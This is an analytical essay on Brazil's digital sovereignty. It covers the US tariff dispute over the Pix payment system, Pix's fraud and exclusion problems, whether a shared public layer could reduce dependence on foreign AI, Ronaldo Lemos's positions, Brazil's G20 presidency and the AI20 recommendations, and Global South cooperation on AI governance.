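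According to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, the US Trade Representative objected that Pix requires large institutions to take part, makes banking apps display it prominently, is free for individuals, and caps fees for businesses. It also objected that the central bank both regulates and operates Pix. ITS Rio's report credits Pix's success to compulsory participation and the central bank's double role, so Brazil would find it hard to satisfy the United States without weakening the system.

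Brazil replied that Pix has no rule aimed at American firms and that the US Federal Reserve also runs an instant payment system, FedNow. But American banks can choose whether to join FedNow, and Brazil conceded in its reply that the two systems are not identical. USTR has a reasonable point about the double role, since a card company that dislikes a Pix rule has to complain to the institution that runs Pix. Brazil could let a separate body make the rules and still keep free use and compulsory membership.

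The United States then imposed a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods from 22 July 2026, exempting various agricultural, aerospace and other products, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USTR Announces Section 301 Tariffs on Brazil* (2026). InfoMoney's *Tarifaço* (2026) reports that Brazil had treated Pix and ethanol as non-negotiable in the talks. On 25 November, USTR proposed an extra 10% tariff on finished aircraft and higher duties on some sugar. Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026) quotes the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying the aim was "to help bring Brazil to the table".

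Xinhua's *Brazil expresses indignation over proposed new U.S. tariffs* (2026) reports that the Brazilian government said it would not yield to the new proposal, which it said was meant to force changes to Pix and other domestic rules. A hearing is due on 14 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the 25% tariff was in force and the additional duties were still a proposal.

No one can say how much of the tariff is due to Pix. In the same finding, the USTR also complains about Brazilian court orders against American social media companies, and about five other subjects. Brazil might have faced a tariff even if it had given way on payments.

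### Fraud and exclusion

*Challenges of Pix and Gov.br*, by the consumer institute Idec, reports that requests for refunds through Pix's special mechanism nearly doubled, from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 4.95 million in 2024. Only about 9% led to even a partial refund. The mechanism could freeze money only in the first account that received it, and thieves had usually moved it on by then. A newer version has a minimum of R$200, but 75% of Pix payments are smaller. Someone who types in the wrong Pix key has no official way to recover the money.

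Five million requests is small compared with tens of billions of payments, but victims still bear most of the losses. Idec recommends the British approach, in which the sending and receiving institutions split the cost of reimbursing victims in full. This seems fair. The central bank had the power to make large banks join Pix, so it could presumably make them reimburse victims too.

Idec also finds that more than 20 million Brazilians cannot use Pix or Gov.br because they have no internet access. Facial recognition on Gov.br may fail for some Black and transgender users, and the portal's in-person help desks operated in only 66 cities as of September 2025. Consumer and digital rights groups have little representation in the Pix Forum, which discusses Pix's rules.

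Both systems also rely partly on foreign companies for operation and technical support. Brazil controls the rules and prices of Pix, but not all of the technology it runs on. It still has much more control over Pix than over the AI models it rents.

### What AI systems could share

The shared layer in AI could be compute, public data sets, or a common interface to models. Compute is the most expensive of these. *Oportunidades de fomento à Infraestrutura de IA no Brasil* (2025), a set of slides for a congressional hearing, estimates that about 70% of AI investment goes to processing infrastructure. The supercomputer in the Brazilian AI Plan would be a shared resource of this kind. But a chip training one laboratory's model can't train another's at the same time, so someone has to ration access, which is rarely necessary with Pix.

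AI costs far more to run than Pix. At the price Lemos gave, the banks would have paid the central bank at most R$80 million for the 80 billion Pix transactions of 2025. Summarising a short document with Kimi K3.1 Pro costs about five centavos at the prices given earlier, or 50 times the charge for a payment. Eighty billion summaries a year would cost about R$4 billion, which would use up the AI Plan's whole budget for infrastructure and AI development in less than 18 months. A small open model would be much cheaper, but the state still couldn't make AI free for everyone just by writing a rule, as it more or less did with payments.

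Models also become outdated quickly. Pix can add features to a design from 2020, but hardly anyone would choose a language model from that year today. The chips would also still be imported.

Public data sets are a better fit. A collection of court rulings, school materials and recordings of regional speech could serve many developers and would remain useful when they replaced their models. It would also help with cultural misrepresentation, provided that the communities concerned had a say in what went into it. Health records would need much stricter controls because a leaked diagnosis cannot be undone, while the central bank can at least try to reverse a fraudulent payment.

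A common interface would be the closest equivalent to Pix. A ministry would send its requests in a standard format, and any approved model could answer them. Part of this standard already exists, since many suppliers accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced. The state could add what that format leaves out: rules on where data goes, records that an agency can take to its next supplier, tests on Brazilian tasks, and a procedure for people harmed by a wrong answer. Pix's experience with fraud is a good reason to settle that procedure before launch.

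Brazil's central bank could compel large banks to join Pix because they need its authorisation to operate, but a foreign AI company could respond to a similar mandate by staying out of Brazil or offering only its weaker models there. Forcing American companies to take part would also invite another trade dispute, since Pix provoked one even though it has no rule against foreign firms.

The deeper flaw in the analogy is that Pix solved a coordination problem. Brazilian banks already had the accounts, customers and money, but they lacked a common way to move the money. Brazil's dependence on foreign AI is largely a production problem, because the country doesn't make the chips or the leading models, and a common standard won't produce them.

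The best reply is that the central bank made Pix work without building any banks, and the state could likewise leave model-building to others and concentrate on making suppliers easy to replace. It can do this by requiring the common interface in its own contracts, without a law that binds every AI company. The federal government already uses more than 300 AI systems, so it is a sizeable market. This reply is convincing for lock-in, which is a coordination problem, as payments were. It is much less convincing for loss of access, because the interface would still need a backup model on Brazilian machines.

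## The Global South's place in AI governance and Brazil's G20 presidency

Lemos tends to say "the developing world" where others say "the Global South". He taught a course at Tsinghua called Technology Policy in the Developing World, and China is one of the developing countries he has studied most closely. In *Conheça a China futurista de carros elétricos, trem-bala e apps de saúde*, Lemos (2019) reported on two months of filming in China. He called the country a dictatorship but wrote that it had found the "Holy Grail" of a developing country, the capacity to innovate.

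His best example is Tecno, a phone brand made in Shenzhen, which gave its phones a camera designed to photograph people with black skin and took 34% of the African market, against 22% for Samsung. Lemos concluded that serving neglected customers was the basis of Shenzhen's innovation. Although the article isn't about AI governance, the example bears on his cultural argument because it suggests that a foreign supplier can sometimes represent people well.

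Another arrangement Lemos found in Shenzhen seems more useful to a country like Brazil. Anyone could bring a brand or a design, and if the manufacturers liked it, they would finance production and wait 60 days for payment. A Kenyan brand, Pace, started this way. The nearest equivalent in AI is building a product on a downloaded Chinese model. Lemos complained that Brazil had yet to discover what Shenzhen could do for it.

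Lemos has at various times regretted that the developing world lacks compute, models that reflect its cultures, and plans for its workers. In an interview summarised in Instituto Millenium's *Inteligência artificial também está substituindo o trabalho cognitivo*, he predicted that countries without a plan for automation would suffer first. This is part of why he believes AI will destroy jobs in Brazil before it does in the United States, though rich countries also lack good plans, which weakens the argument. In 2024 he had a different complaint, fearing that Brazil would have nothing original to say while it held the G20 presidency, one of the best positions in world politics.

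### What a G20 presidency can do

The G20 is an informal group of 19 large economies, the European Union and, since 2023, the African Union. Brazil held its presidency from December 2023 to November 2024. The country that holds the presidency organises the agenda, as Albuquerque (2024) explains in *O Brasil na presidência do G20*. It also chooses the priorities, hosts the meetings and steers the drafting. But the members work by consensus, so a single government can block a sentence it dislikes, and the final declaration is not binding. Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The artificial intelligence race and the first international treaty on AI* (2024) suggests that a binding global agreement on AI may be too ambitious for the G20. That seems right, since the United States, China and the European Union are all members and regulate AI in very different ways.

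A G20 presidency can make an idea popular, as India's did in 2023 with digital public infrastructure. In *Brazil Can Shine Bright with Artificial Intelligence at the G20*, Lemos (2024) wanted Brazil to do the same, but he doubted that it would because its showpiece was its federal AI bill, which he considered too European. He cited a Digital Innovation Movement study, which found that about a third of the bill's provisions referred to the European framework, and that 95% of the text created obligations or bureaucracy while only 5% dealt with national competitiveness. Lemos added that the bill hardly mentioned jobs.

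These figures need some caution because the Digital Innovation Movement is an association of digital companies. Counting provisions is also an odd way to judge a law, since nearly every clause of a food safety law imposes an obligation too.

His complaint about the process is stronger. The public had 14 days, from 24 April to 8 May 2024, to comment on a draft that was 66% new. Lemos called for a three-month consultation, followed by an original law that also covered employment, competitiveness and education, which Brazil could then present to the G20. He wanted a return to the participatory democracy that he thought Brazil had practised between 1988 and 2014. The second date probably refers to the Marco Civil, which President Dilma Rousseff signed in April 2014 at the opening of NETmundial, an international meeting on internet governance in São Paulo. Brazil had therefore once done almost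 exactly what he was proposing.

The timetable was unrealistic, though. A consultation that began in mid-May would have ended in mid-August, leaving three months to redraft the bill and get it through both houses before the leaders met on 18 November. Even without the longer consultation, the Senate didn't pass the bill until December, after the summit. A year later, ITS Rio and Abranet, an association of internet companies, ran a public consultation on Lemos's own Goiás law, but the state assembly then rushed the law through.

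India's example also points to an easier route than the one Lemos chose. India impressed other governments with systems that were already running, and Brazil had one in Pix, which Lemos mentions in the column. Brazil could have offered to help other countries build something similar without passing a new law.

Lemos's position is closest to non-alignment, with Brazil leading by example. He objects to copying Europe, admires China's industry but not its political system, and in his mining paper tries to attract investors who want an alternative to China.

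### What Brazil obtained

Brazil put AI on the G20's agenda, and the group agreed on general language about it. When the digital economy ministers met in Maceió in September 2024, one of their main themes was using AI for sustainable development and to reduce inequality. In Rio two months later, the leaders recognised the United Nations' role in AI cooperation and called for help with building capacity in developing countries. They also took up proposals from trade unions, according to Brasil de Fato's *G20 e inteligência artificial no mundo do trabalho* (2024). The leaders' passage on AI did not commit any funding or computing power, or set a deadline.

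The Brazilian government's own fact sheet, on gov.br, is modest about AI. It counts 134 meetings during the presidency and lists results by subject, including a commitment to triple the world's renewable capacity under energy and a set of key principles under trade. Under the digital economy, it lists a "discussion" of how AI relates to sustainable development and inequality.

Even language like this can be useful, because officials quote old declarations when they negotiate new ones, and it is easier to repeat a call for capacity building than to introduce one. But a ministry in Maputo could do nothing with it the following year.

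### AI20

ITS Rio tried to influence the G20 from outside. In July 2024 it held a conference in Rio with three German partners: the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, the Hans-Bredow-Institut and the German Center for Research and Innovation São Paulo. ITS Rio's *AI20* advertised a full day of three panels and a fireside chat. In *AI20*, Mazin, Sylvan and colleagues followed with recommendations on regulatory sandboxes, public information and copyright. Lemos isn't among the named collaborators, so the recommendations should count as the views of the institute he founded and its partners.

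A regulatory sandbox is a controlled trial in which the authorities change the usual rules so that a company can test something new and both sides can learn from it. Mazin and colleagues give two examples. In Rio, the city used one to test drones that would carry drinks to kiosks on the beach at Barra da Tijuca. In France, parliament let the police test automated video surveillance that looks for "suspicious" events, despite criticism from human rights groups. Mazin and colleagues sensibly want tighter safeguards where a trial has more effect on people's rights. They also admit that adding ethical requirements conflicts with a sandbox's purpose of simplifying the rules.

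The sandbox chapter deals most directly with dependence. Mazin and colleagues warn that a trial can leave local organisations dependent on one or a few dominant providers of proprietary systems. For example, a city might test a foreign company's traffic system for a year. The company would learn from the city's data, the staff would learn only that system, and no competitor could match the company when the city came to buy. Mazin and colleagues propose opening the trial to all similar companies and licensing the improved technology to others afterwards. Such licensing would work well against lock-in, though a company with a valuable closed model might refuse to take part on those terms. They also share Lemos's worry about the "Brussels effect", the spread of European rules to other countries, and say it could cause problems for what they call the majority world.

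The public information chapter recommends using AI to search, summarise and simplify official documents. Brazil already had relevant projects, including Serenata de Amor, which flags suspicious public spending, and ChatTCU, an assistant for staff at the federal audit court. The risks the chapter lists include trouble with languages, dialects and cultural context. These risks matter because a plain-language summary that drops one exception from a benefits rule could lead a family to believe it doesn't qualify.

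On copyright, the collaborators want the G20 to agree that an AI system can't be an author. They would let authors opt their work out of training data, and make the provider of an AI tool liable for infringing output unless the user asked for the infringement. It's unclear how the liability rule would apply to open models. A Brazilian agency that downloads a Chinese model, trains it further and offers it to the public might count as the provider, which would give it a reason to rent a closed model instead. That incentive would work against the preference for open models in Lemos's Goiás law.

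Mazin and colleagues' largest request is for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) to call a diplomatic conference to amend the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. They argue that differences between national laws encourage developers to choose the most convenient country and could leave smaller markets neglected. But revising the convention requires a unanimous vote, so one country with a large AI industry could block it. The two successes they cite, on books for blind readers and on genetic resources and traditional knowledge, were new treaties that each country could choose whether to join. A new treaty would be a more realistic aim here too, although the countries where most AI companies are based could stay out.

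Under the recommendations, AI should respect local context and linguistic diversity, and data collection should respect communities' traditional ways of sharing knowledge, which is close to Lemos's concern. The recommendations don't cover compute or specify who would pay for training data in Guarani or Makhuwa.

The T20, the G20's official group for think tanks, gave more attention to inequality between countries than AI20 did. *Transformação Digital Inclusiva* (2024) presents the recommendations of its digital task force from a Global South perspective. It draws on "data justice", which roughly means fairness in how data makes people visible, represents them and affects their treatment. The T20 group treats the gap between countries as part of the problem to be solved, while AI20 discusses it mainly as a side effect of sandboxes, European rules or copyright. Most of AI20's proposals would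 suit Germany about as well as Brazil, perhaps because most of its partners were German.

### After the presidency

Brazil had another chance in July 2025, when it hosted the summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India and China. The group's leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance, asking for a central role for the UN, capacity building in developing countries and respect for national laws. At the G20 summit in Johannesburg that November, Lula called for countries to have sovereignty over AI and over the knowledge and added value of their critical minerals (Verdélio 2025, in *G20*). Lemos draws a similar link in his mining paper. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and then took over the G20 presidency for 2026, which shows how little a country can do to protect its priorities after its presidency ends.

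The AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 was the first in its series to take place in the Global South. Days beforehand, Sharma and Munga's *South-South AI Collaboration* (2026) described it as an opportunity to try out and formalise new kinds of cooperation between developing countries. The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) credits the summit with showing how poorer countries' needs could be central to the agenda, though the South Centre is an intergovernmental body of developing countries and so has reason to want the summit to look like a success. *From Participation to Agenda-Setting*, by the Brazilian digital rights organisation Data Privacy Brasil, treats New Delhi as evidence of the limits of these meetings, and looks to internet governance for a better model before the next summit, in Switzerland in 2027.

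The two organisations are partly judging different things, because a summit can give developing countries' governments a prominent role while giving their citizens only a minor one.

The UN has set up an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The South Centre wants the two to connect the summits with the UN's discussions. Sequera Buzarquis argues in *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, a contribution to the first dialogue, that existing rules are insufficient and non-binding, and that rapid deployment deepens the imbalance of power between North and South.

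Lemos has tried India's approach. In 2025 he coordinated a council on technology and innovation for COP30, the UN climate conference in Brazil, which proposed public digital infrastructure for climate governance. A shared system for climate data is easier to agree on than rules for AI, because governments can start using it without first settling who regulates whom.

### Do Brazil and China want the same thing?

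The term "Global South" covers countries whose interests in AI conflict. China exports models and refines nearly all the world's rare earths, while Brazil rents models and wants to refine some rare earths itself. Lemos's own 2024 figure for AI infrastructure groups China with the United States rather than with the Global South.

Chinese scholars acknowledge the differences too. In *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, Cai and Guan (2026) sort the countries into types by AI capability, with Pacific island and Caribbean states as examples of one type. Brazil can plausibly ask for a supercomputer, but a Caribbean island might do better with a share of someone else's and help negotiating with suppliers.

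Mesquita and Lucena, in *O Levante dos Algoritmos do Sul*, reply that cooperation between China and Brazil is part of a deliberate BRICS strategy to become a centre of technological leadership and challenge Silicon Valley. The strategy may well be deliberate, but so far the members have agreed on points that are easy for all of them to support, such as a role for the UN and more training courses. A better test would be whether China helped Brazil to separate its own rare earths, since that would create a competitor to China. China also has other ways to organise developing countries. Brasil de Fato's *Compor uma sinfonia popular da IA* (2026) discusses the July 2026 founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Beijing had proposed the year before. Brazil would have less influence in a body that China created than in one whose rules Brazil helped to write.

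A more convincing reply is that countries can cooperate on one subject without being allies on everything. China's AI companies gain users by publishing their models, and Brazil gains models it can keep, so both have an interest in keeping downloads legal. Brazil and India could work together on shared public systems, and Brazil and Mozambique on Portuguese-language data. Such cooperation fits Lemos's non-aligned position better than a bloc would. It also means Brazil can't speak for the Global South as a whole, and shouldn't assume that a deal that suits Brazil will also suit Kenya.

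### Workers and communities

Rafael Grohmann, a Brazilian scholar of platform work at the University of Toronto, makes the different criticism that state-led sovereignty can leave out workers and communities. A government could own the data centre, the model and the contract, and still use the system to cut benefits or monitor its staff. The risk is also uneven within a country. Brasil de Fato cites an International Labour Organization estimate that automation threatens Brazilian women twice as much as men.

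The criticism applies to some of Lemos's work. The Goiás minerals law that grew out of his proposal gives mining communities no place on the committee that sets priorities. On AI, Lemos worries about jobs more than many technology lawyers do, but he mostly treats them as something for the government to plan for and says less about what workers should be able to refuse or negotiate.

In his defence, he demanded a long public consultation on the federal bill, and the Marco Civil shows that he knows how to run one. States also have powers that communities lack. A cooperative can't tax a data centre, make a bank join a payment system or negotiate over tariffs with Washington. The technology group of the MTST, Brazil's homeless workers' movement, built Contrate Quem Luta, a chatbot service that helps customers hire the movement's members. The workers control the service, but it runs on WhatsApp,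 which Meta owns. Changing that would probably take a public alternative or a rule requiring Meta to open its network to others, and only a government could provide either.

Grohmann's point still holds for how the government uses those powers. A consultation lets people comment only once, and officials can ignore those comments more easily than a vote. Goiás could start by giving a vote to Minaçu, the town with the rare-earth mine.
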